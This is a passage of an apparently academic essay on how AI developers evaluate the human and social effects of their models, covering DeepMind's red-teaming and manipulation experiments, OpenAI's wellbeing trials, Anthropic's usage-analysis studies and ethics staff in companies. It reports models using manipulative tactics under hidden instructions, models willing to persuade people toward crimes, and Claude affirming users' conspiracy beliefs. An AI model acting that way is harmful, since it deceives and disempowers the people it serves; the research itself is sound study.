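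Google DeepMind has gone furthest towards the human interaction layer in its release testing. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among four areas of severe risk, along with weapons, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind (2026) says its manipulation studies are the foundation for how it tests models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Whether a model can manipulate someone depends on the person as well as the model, so these studies bring evidence about people into a procedure built around technical dangers. However, the company calls the threshold a "Critical Capability Level", and its rules treat a finding about how a person and a model interact as a property of the model.

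Disclosure may also be improving in places. Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) in November, just after Reuel and colleagues finished their searches. The company says the card contains more essential information than earlier ones, and hopes that details of the training data, distribution and intended uses will help developers who build on the model.

Companies also acknowledge the limits of their tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. It added that finding no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This is good scientific practice and close to what DeepMind's researchers had argued in 2023. But OpenAI added this remark about context when it already had the results, so the remark is weak evidence that context shaped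 the tests.

These examples show that evidence from outside the laboratory can enter release testing, but not how much of the testing it makes up. Counting it would require debatable decisions about classification. For example, a manipulation test could go under human interaction because of its origins or under capability because of its use.

### What a better count would still miss

Counts based on publications miss work that companies keep to themselves. When a report contains nothing on privacy, the developer may have failed to run a test, leaving even the company uninformed, or may have run one and withheld the result from everyone else. The interviews suggest that both happen.

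Counts are also a poor guide to quality. Reuel and colleagues assessed whether developers had reported an evaluation and in how much detail, but state that they did not judge whether it was sound. A developer could get the top score by documenting a poor benchmark in detail. Reuel and colleagues also warn that drawing attention to gaps could encourage superficial compliance, and that evaluations without input from affected communities may reflect only researchers' assumptions about those communities. A count by layer has the same weakness, since a company could double its share of human interaction studies by running short online surveys of people who have little in common with those at risk.

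Even a large increase in good studies of users and society would only partly satisfy constructivists, because a laboratory could measure its effects on millions of users without examining its own decisions. It would do well on a count of evaluations by layer but badly on whether those evaluations examine the developer.

On that test, the survey that omits the outer layers is more revealing. Outsiders can't establish how much energy and money a company uses to make its models, or how it treats its annotators, without the company's help. Academics can test a commercial model for bias by prompting it, but they can't find out that way what the company paid its annotators. Only 15 of the 186 release reports contained anything about annotators' labour, and Reuel and colleagues found no third-party results on it. One interviewee from a non-profit said that improvement would require ways for people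 without technical training to convey their own experience, and on this subject those people would include the annotators.

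## Controlled experiments with human participants

Experiments can establish whether people think or act differently after using a model, which benchmarks and counts of disclosures cannot. Google DeepMind's largest such experiment involved more than 10,000 people, and the company used a smaller version of it when deciding whether to release Gemini 3 Pro. The experiment is the clearest example so far of evaluation at the human interaction layer. In an earlier DeepMind study, people only judged a model's answers, but the study showed that the choice of judges matters.

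### Judges from the targeted group

For that earlier study, *STAR* (short for "sociotechnical approach to red teaming"), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 conversations in which people tried to make a proprietary model misbehave. A program randomly assembled instructions for each of the 225 red-teamers. The instructions specified which rule of the company's content policy to make the model break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Asian men.

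Two annotators from the targeted group then rated whether the model had broken the rule and explained their ratings. If the ratings were far apart, a third member of the group read both explanations and gave a judgement. The researchers treated experience of being a target as a form of expertise, alongside the training of the doctors and fact-checkers who rated other conversations.

Outsiders also rated some of the conversations, to test whether the matching made a difference. Members of the targeted group found a violation in 45 percent of cases and outsiders in 39 percent, according to the table of results, although the text gives 30 percent for outsiders. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech (50 percent versus 41) but not for stereotypes (44 versus 41). Members of the group seemed to mark down indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes more often,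 while outsiders seemed to object more often when the model failed to contradict a prejudiced user and to give it more credit for disclaimers.

A constructivist would expect this disagreement, since different groups also found different faults in the bicycle. A majority vote among all annotators could have hidden it. But the annotators were applying rules that Google had written, and they could not add their own. The study was also limited to English and a few labels for race and gender, and the team could not recruit as many Asian men, Hispanic men and non-binary people as it wanted.

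### The manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested whether a model's words affected people, which STAR had not done. Laura Weidinger, who led the work on the 2023 framework, is one of the paper's two senior authors.

The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence and leaves the person free to weigh it. On this definition, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, which the researchers call process harm. If it succeeds, it may also cause outcome harm by leading people to act against their own interests.

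The nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, with 10,101 participants from crowd-working platforms. All participants first rated their view on a question from 0 to 100. About a third then read static cards that favoured one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. These instructions also required particular manipulative tactics in half of the conversations, and prohibited deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation in the other half.

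Afterwards, participants restated their view and faced two practical choices, one of them involving money:

- In the policy experiments, British participants discussed police use of facial recognition, high-speed rail or tax breaks for private schools. They could then sign a petition and donate some of a £3 bonus to a campaign.
- In finance, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra bonus on their strategy.
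- In health, they chose between two food supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects or less certain ones. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaigns, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers debriefed everyone with a video and a compulsory quiz.

Participants who initially opposed the promoted side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who were neutral or already leaned towards it counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least halfway from their starting score to the end of the scale.

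### Effects by subject and country

Akbulut and colleagues report most effects as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 99 people strengthened their belief after reading the cards and 489 did not, for odds of about 0.2. After talking to the model with manipulative instructions, 316 did and 328 did not, for odds of almost 1. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the model with manipulative instructions and the second is for the model with only a covert goal.

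| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model clearly changed beliefs about policy and finance. Its effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. It persuaded more people to sign petitions, but the rise in donations, from 12 to about 15 percent of participants, could have been due to chance. Finance was the only subject in which it reliably affected what people did with money. There, 62 percent staked their bonus after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, compared with 52 percent after reading the cards. In health, the model given only a covert goal was worse than the cards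 at strengthening beliefs.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a result in one subject does not predict the result in another. Their raw counts complicate that conclusion. With manipulative instructions, the model strengthened the beliefs of 49 percent of eligible participants in finance, 56 percent in policy and 59 percent in health, compared with 17, 47 and 58 percent for the cards. Finance stands out on this measure because the cards did so badly there, even though the model's own rate was also lowest in finance. The results for switching sides fit the researchers' ranking a little better, since the model's rate was highest in finance (65 percent), though it was higher in health (55 percent) than in policy (49 percent).

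The researchers recognise that participants may have found the health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. They also suspect that Gemini's safeguards on medical subjects made its conversation dull, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. "Context" in this study therefore includes the subject, the wording of the cards and the company's safeguards, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

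The evidence about countries is weaker. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues infer that findings about manipulation in one region may not hold in another. But these tests combined all the participants in a country, regardless of what they had read or discussed, and the paper gives no odds ratios by country. The tests show that Indian participants made different choices, but not that the model affected them differently than the cards did. The policies and the sums of money also varied by country.

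### Manipulative tactics and persuasion

The researchers also measured how often the model used manipulative tactics. After consulting academics from several disciplines, they chose eight to measure, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented urgency, and "othering" (disparaging or unfairly blaming an outside group). They then used a second language model to check every reply from the policy experiments for these tactics.

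The study found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of replies when the model's instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8 percent when they gave only a covert goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on any of the four policy outcomes. People who encountered othering, or attempts to make them doubt their sources of information, were more likely to move towards the model's position, while people who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to.

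Participants may have changed their minds mostly because of ordinary argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts anyone who changed their mind, whether through manipulation or because of a good point. They cite large experiments by other researchers in which facts and evidence made AI persuasive about politics. Appeals to fear and guilt may also put people off, or the model may have used them once a participant was already resisting. A correlation can't distinguish these explanations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

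Detecting the tactics was difficult too. The second model was right 95 percent of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched human labels only 57 percent of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. Frequent errors of this kind would make any real link between tactics and outcomes look weaker than it is.

Even with these doubts, the finding matters for how companies test models. The researchers had hoped to find a strong link between a model's behaviour and its influence on people, because developers could then estimate influence before release from behaviour alone, which is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of participants. They did not find one, and recommend measuring both. This supports the framework's claim that a score for a model's output is only a proxy for harm.

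### Into the release decision for Gemini 3 Pro

The method became part of Google's release procedure before the full study came out. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" enough that additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. A lower "alert threshold" is meant to signal that a model may be approaching that level.

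Two months later, Google DeepMind reported the results for Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues present their paper as a fuller account of the methods behind the manipulation results in the model card. The release test had 610 participants in Britain: 421 talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and manipulative tactics it could use, and 189 read cards instead. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards but not significantly more persuasive than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company stated that the results did not come near the alert threshold and judged the model acceptable to release.

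Neither the report on Gemini nor the framework gives a number for that threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came to it. Google set the threshold, and its own experts chose which high-risk subjects to concentrate on. The company may consult outsiders, but its internal governance bodies decide whether a risk is acceptable. Outside testers examined the model before release, using about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, but they assessed its answers and not how those answers affected people.

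The procedure also left out part of what the researchers meant by harm. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when instructed only to help a user decide. Akbulut and colleagues consider attempted manipulation harmful in itself. But the Frontier Safety Framework focuses on outcomes, so the company relied mainly on the persuasion results and promised to keep monitoring the tactics. The published test covered only one country and measured behaviour through petitions and donations, although the later paper recommends testing a model in each high-risk subject and place where people are likely to use it.

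The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still describes the manipulation threshold as "exploratory". It introduces lower thresholds, for harm that is significant but not severe, for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues warn that minor harm to many individuals could become serious for a society. Such harm could fall below the company's only threshold for manipulation.

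Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) later argued in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety studies should be designed above all to avoid missing a real danger. When a study finds no significant difference, they want researchers to test whether any remaining effect is small enough to ignore, because a small study can easily miss a large effect. Google DeepMind reported no such test for its comparison of the two Gemini models.

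The research organisation FAR.AI tests whether models will attempt to persuade people of things ranging from the merits of cake over pie to joining a terrorist group. In the test, first released in August 2025, many models that refused to help with a crime directly were willing to persuade somebody else to commit it. According to the follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT and Claude models improved while Gemini got worse. FAR.AI does not measure whether anyone is persuaded, so its findings don't contradict Google's results, but they do concern attempts to persuade, to which Google's threshold gives little weight.

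### Context as a list of conditions

There are good reasons to count the manipulation study as convergence. Akbulut and colleagues argue against reducing manipulation to a single score, and their results give developers a reason to test a product where people will use it. King (2026) says in Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that the company is releasing all the materials needed to repeat it, so a university or a consumer group could choose other subjects and measures.

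But the study varies context only by topic and country, with three of each. Indian and British participants differed, but the researchers did not examine the institutions that might explain why, such as the regulation of financial advice or people's trust in campaign groups. They also removed some of the ordinary protections against manipulation. Someone at home can look up a claim or ask a friend, but participants in the policy experiments could not leave the browser window, because they might have discovered that the campaign groups in the study did not exist. Crowdworkers with only a small bonus at stake may also be less careful than people investing their savings, or more alert because they know they are in a study and suspect a trick.

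Participants had no say in what counted as manipulation either. Academics helped choose the tactics, and the published questionnaire did not ask participants whether they felt manipulated. Asking them would not have been enough, because some did not notice. In finance, participants tended to agree that the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision (3.8 out of 5 on average), although it was following hidden instructions. A constructivist would want to interview participants after the debriefing, once they knew what the model had been doing, and revise the list of tactics based on their answers.

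Akbulut and colleagues discuss several of these limits. An online experiment is necessarily removed from ordinary life, and causing participants real harm would be unethical, so the researchers used small stakes as a proxy for larger ones. An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. The study did not cover voice or video, influence on whole groups, highly personalised techniques, or conversations about companionship, romance and mental health. King is less consistent, describing the method as a validated way to measure manipulation "in the real world" but then noting that behaviour in the study does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors". Google DeepMind is now looking for ethical ways to study more sensitive subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

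The design also determines who can be the manipulator. The model follows a hidden instruction in every conversation, and Google's framework classifies manipulation as misuse. This approach is reasonable for studying propagandists and fraudsters, but it leaves out commercial choices like the imagined companion chatbot's farewell message. Studying those choices would require varying the product itself.

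### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a pair of studies in March 2025. In one, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

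The voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to produce less dependence than open-ended ones. Across all the groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. Because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, this last result does not show that heavy use caused these differences. Lonely people may use the chatbot more.

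Phang and colleagues' companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combines the trial with an automated analysis of more than three million conversations on the live service and a survey of over 4,000 users. Very high use correlated with signs of dependence in both the platform data and the trial. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so averaging over all users would have hidden most of what the researchers were looking for. The platform data cover people using the product for their own purposes, which no recruited sample can match, but they lack random assignment and only OpenAI could supply them.

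The trial had 981 participants, less than a tenth as many as DeepMind's study, but it lasted a month instead of a single session and covered a subject that Akbulut and colleagues left for later. It also treated the manner of the chatbot's voice, which a company chooses, as a possible cause of what happens to users. That goes some way towards examining the developer, but the trial did not examine why a company would prefer one voice to another.

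## Laboratories' studies of real-world use

Anthropic and OpenAI now regularly publish studies of their own usage records, such as OpenAI's research on emotional use, which drew on ChatGPT conversations. Such studies are the closest that most companies come to evaluating the systemic impact layer, although DeepMind's framework assigns that layer mainly to third parties.

### From private conversations to group summaries

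*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use AI, in which language models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of groups of them. A company can't simply have its staff read the conversations, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and business plans, and because there are far too many conversations to read.

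Suppose someone asks Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to word a complaint to a landlord about a broken boiler. Clio would process the conversation in four steps:

1. It extracts "facets", or attributes, of the conversation. A program counts the exchanges, and a model answers questions such as what task the user wanted done. The model has instructions to omit private details, so its answer might be "write a complaint about a home repair".
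2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together. The complaint would probably join other letters to landlords.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, in a hierarchy. An analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to letters about housing.

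Clio also drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. Finally, a model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information. Anthropic's definition of private information includes anything that would identify a 15-person business.

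In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category. An audit of its results for 5,000 real conversations found no groups containing private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. But when Anthropic uses Clio to catch abuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

The main attraction of this method is that researchers do not have to decide in advance what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues found people using Claude to interpret dreams and run tabletop role-playing games. They also found that conversations in Japanese were more likely than those in other languages to concern elderly care. They cite DeepMind's framework in arguing that lists of AI risks often lack evidence of how people really use the technology.

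### Tax returns, recipes and job security

The Anthropic Economic Index uses Clio to track AI's effects on work. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), the first edition drew on about a million conversations from one week and kept only those about work. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and included personal use, coursework, and long tasks that Claude does largely by itself.

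Usage followed people's daily routines and the calendar. Requests for news peaked at 7 a.m., for recipes at 6 p.m. and for sleep advice at about 5 a.m. Personal use rose from around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

This edition also sorts what Claude produces into more than 30 kinds of "artifact". The most common were explanations (17 percent of conversations), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). How much people delegated depended heavily on the product. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat products, but one human instruction in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

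Anthropic linked usage records to a survey for the first time, covering about 9,700 respondents and up to 20 sessions for each. One in ten thought they would probably lose their own job within a year, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing theirs. People who most often handed whole tasks over to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They also reported learning as much as everyone else, though Anthropic warns that self-assessments can't rule out a loss of skill.

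Anthropic acknowledges that the respondents don't represent the general population. Only 12 percent were women, and about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American employees. The survey also left out infrequent users, so it would miss someone whose employer had replaced her with Claude unless she used Claude regularly herself.

OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers a much larger service. It follows the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers used an automated classifier on a sample that OpenAI puts at 1.5 million conversations. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of all messages. Practical guidance, requests for information and writing made up nearly 80 percent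 of conversations, while programming and self-expression were small shares.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the record to September 2026. It excludes Codex, the company's coding product, and accounts managed by organisations, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. OpenAI does not ask users their gender but estimates it from their first names.

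### When people hand over their judgement

Anthropic has also used Clio to study a subject less comfortable for the company. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could leave people less in control of their own lives. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers, or acts against her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

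The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from mid-December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant material, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Clio's grouping method then produced descriptions of the patterns.

Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, and severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. At least moderate potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software. In some cases Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies or relatives were conspiring against them. In others it wrote users' romantic messages in full, and some users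 regretted sending them. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because people may not notice the distortion or come back to report it.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than average, and they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The study could not establish the cause of the increase, since the people who submit ratings may have changed. Because such ratings can shape a model's training, the researchers also used 360 invented prompts to test a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers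 were.

This last experiment examines the developer more than the other usage studies do, because it tests part of Anthropic's own training process as a possible cause of harm. It does not address why a company might prefer to keep an approving customer, and its prompts were not typical of real use.

The rates are also less exact than they look. The classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a case that humans rated moderate and the classifier rated severe counted as agreement. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise or applying them to other companies' assistants.

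### Who chose the categories

All these results depend on categories that company staff chose or approved. The topics in the ChatGPT study come from a taxonomy that OpenAI developed to understand how people use its product. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. OpenAI's researchers called this use "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. But United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives a total of about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and 1.9 percent of that would be nearly 50 million. The category may also miss some personal use, because a request to word a letter to an estranged brother might count as writing.

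Readers who see only the totals can easily mistake a category for a judgement of value. Anthropic reported that 93 percent of conversations produced an artifact, and an explanation counts as an artifact whether or not it is correct. *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (Free Press Journal, 2026) described this as 93 percent of conversations "producing useful outcomes". Anthropic did try to measure success in an earlier edition of the Index, but it did so by asking Claude about each conversation. OpenAI said the wide adoption of ChatGPT supported its belief that access to AI should be a basic right, but figures on how many people use a product, and for what, can't establish that they have a right to it.

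The most frequent uses may not be the most important. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that scientific researchers used Claude most for data analysis across 207,049 sessions. When Anthropic surveyed scientists, they ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results.

The definition in the disempowerment study leaves out a class of harm. Sharma and colleagues chose to study situational disempowerment partly because they could measure it from single transcripts, the only ones they could use under privacy rules. On their definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his circumstances and acts on his own values. A welfare claimant who knows that an algorithm has cut off her benefits and that she has nobody to appeal to would not count as disempowered either. The researchers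 say that such structural disempowerment needs future work.

These choices do not always favour the company. Clio's instructions tell the model to prefer descriptions that state harmful behaviour clearly, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the results can exaggerate, for example by describing ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". The appendix adds that Clio's published accuracy figures apply to the topics of conversations, and that nobody had validated its judgements of a model's behaviour or a user's emotions in the same way. Sharma and colleagues avoided part of this problem by checking their classifiers against human ratings.

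### Whether outsiders can check

In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, researchers told Guo that companies release only the usage data they want the public to see. Anka Reuel, who led the study of what developers disclose, said, "There is no independent source to corroborate it". She co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations with AI. OpenAI describes credible measurement as part of public infrastructure, but outsiders can only download its figures and cannot repeat the classification of private messages behind them.

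In 2026 Anthropic tried a partial remedy by inviting groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to design studies using Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026). Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the studies only for accuracy, users' privacy, confidential information and information that could help people break its rules, and the researchers were free to publish inconvenient findings.

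The Stanford group asked how much responsibility people hand over. Earlier research had suggested that people delegate minor tasks and keep the consequential ones, which affect others or are hard to undo. The group found that users delegated consequential work in more than half of conversations. In nearly three-quarters, though, the user set the direction and Claude assisted.

The outside researchers chose the questions and drew the conclusions, which is a real transfer of control. But Anthropic picked researchers it already knew and trusted, and its staff reviewed every group description before release and had the final say on what data to share. They redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the descriptions in each study, mainly to avoid revealing how users got around safeguards. Anthropic has since published the same data the researchers received.

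No researcher saw a Claude conversation, so none could check whether a description was accurate. They could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but its users are more inclined to casual and creative writing, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with Claude's users. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. The privacy that makes checking difficult does appear to be real, since a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed.

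### What a transcript leaves out

Defenders of this research can point to its scale. If severe reality distortion occurs in 0.076 percent of conversations, an ethnographer would have to read about 1,300 of them to expect one case. People may also tell a chatbot things they would hide from an interviewer. And a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to report that users tend to approve of conversations that could mislead them. These studies have found harms and uses that benchmarks and small field studies would probably miss.

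However, they study use almost exclusively. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot track what users do in the real world after a conversation, and they recommend adding qualitative research and surveys. When a student asks for an essay, the log may record "coursework" and "academic paper", but not whether the teacher allowed it or the student handed it in. When Claude tells someone that her husband is a narcissist, the data include nothing from the husband. The disempowerment study found that potential reality distortion most often concerned third parties' thoughts and motives, but it measured the risk only to the user.

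Workplace use is even harder to observe. The original Clio research and OpenAI's individual data both leave out accounts that employers manage. Even if Anthropic included them, Clio would discard a practice found only at one small firm, because its privacy rules protect small organisations as well as individuals. An ethnographer would want to know about the practices that these thresholds remove.

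Interviews can reveal some of what usage logs miss. A log records what people typed, so it would not reveal the missing procedure that Dobbe and Wolters found at two banks, though those banks used older forms of machine learning. Customers' conversations also could not have revealed the political motive for downplaying bias that a company employee described to Reuel and colleagues in 2025. However, the bank interviews could not establish how often employees misread a model's output, which a log might help to estimate.

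Anthropic has also begun to collect people's own accounts, using an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 people in 159 countries about how AI had affected them. Users can describe consequences that don't appear in transcripts, but the company's software asks the questions, and nobody observes the workplace or talks to the user's manager.

Anthropic's research on its own workplace is the closest it has come to studying an institution. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Anthropic was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and hiring managers were putting more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced,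 so they were building tools to monitor the agents instead.

In this research, the use of AI is part of an explanation that also includes hiring, supervision and the organisation of work, much as machinery was in the coal mine studies. But Anthropic published the research about itself, and the research examines the company as an employer rather than as the developer that decides when a model is safe. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck on how much the agents can produce. A safety evaluator would also want to know which decisions about Anthropic's models now depend on work that no employee has read.

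## What evaluation results change inside companies and in politics

A finding about users or society changes nothing until someone with authority acts on it. Social scientists learned this in two biology programmes that paid them to study the social side of the science, before AI companies began to hire them.

### Earlier experience in biology

The American part of the Human Genome Project had an ethics budget from its launch in 1990. James Watson, its first head at the National Institutes of Health, had promised about 3 percent of the money for ethical, legal and social questions, and the share later rose to 5 percent. Researchers used it to study genetic privacy, the effects of testing, and discrimination by insurers and employers. But they had no say over the sequencing. They also had no official way to get their findings to lawmakers, which a House of Representatives committee criticised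 in 1992. Congress passed a law against genetic discrimination in 2008, five years after the project finished, and research of this kind had helped make the case for it. The programme had some effect on politics and probably much less on the science.

Synthetic biologists, who design organisms from standard genetic parts, seemed to offer social scientists a closer partnership. In 2006 the US National Science Foundation funded a research centre called SynBERC, where the anthropologist Paul Rabinow led the social scientists working on a strand called Human Practices. He wanted them to shape the research with the biologists from the beginning. In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett recall that the biologists mostly expected help with public fears and showed little interest in anything that would change their own work. The centre eventually replaced Rabinow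 as head of the strand. The book gives only Rabinow and Bennett's side of the dispute, but other social scientists had similar experiences. In 2015, Andrew Balmer, Jane Calvert and others who had worked with British synthetic biologists wrote that their collaborators expected them to fill roles including "representative of the public" and "trophy wife".

Nobody had to plan this. If a funder requires a social component, scientists who have only a vague idea of what social scientists do will probably offer them a service role.

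### Ethics staff in technology companies

Technology companies later created similar jobs voluntarily. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. They found that three beliefs common in the industry shaped the work: that clever people can reason their way through ethical problems without outside help, that technology can solve those problems, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. An ethics owner who wanted results had to work within those beliefs, even when outside critics objected to them.

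*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and two colleagues, describes the obstacles in more practical terms. The employees they interviewed struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded progress on metrics, and ethics was hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these employees relied on to learn what was going on and persuade people to act. Raising concerns was therefore personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

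Ali and her colleagues call the result decoupling, meaning that a company's policies, its practices and their outcomes have little to do with one another. Launch dates and bonus schemes alone can produce decoupling, even if nobody means to deceive the public. Critics who talk of "ethics washing" usually imply that somebody did.

Evaluation could help with the second obstacle by giving ethics staff numbers to support their arguments, but concerns without numbers may then be ignored. Even numbers may not be enough, since a company employee told Reuel and colleagues in 2025 that evaluations often went ahead only when they served the business or a regulator demanded them. All these interviews record what staff remember and are willing to disclose, and they miss decisions that managers made without consulting staff.

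### What DeepMind changed for Gemini

Google DeepMind's 2024 report on evaluating its Gemini models is an early account of what happened when researchers who had called for studies of people and society tested a product. Weidinger and colleagues repeat that call in the report, and in their conclusion they urge evaluators to "measure what matters, not what is easy to measure".

For Gemini, the teams mostly used the easier methods, relying primarily on fixed benchmarks that a computer marks automatically, such as BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias. To keep up with the demand for results, they also used software that imitates human raters' judgements of whether an answer breaks the rules. Human testers talked with the model and adapted their attacks to its replies, but they were testing its behaviour, not its effect on them. The report cites experiments at several AI laboratories as proof that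 experiments with users are feasible, but it describes none on Gemini.

How people used earlier releases suggested that they would ask about medicine, employment and current affairs, so the teams paid particular attention to answers on those topics in testing. When Google DeepMind's internal council on responsibility and safety reviewed early models that handled images and video, it found the available measures of bias inadequate, so researchers developed new ones.

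Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluations inform decisions about how people may use a model, but they mention no release that Google delayed or altered because of a result. Companies have reasons to keep such decisions confidential, so the omission does not prove that Google made none. The changes they do describe are to the research agenda, which a company can alter without cancelling a product or delaying a launch.

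### The update that users liked

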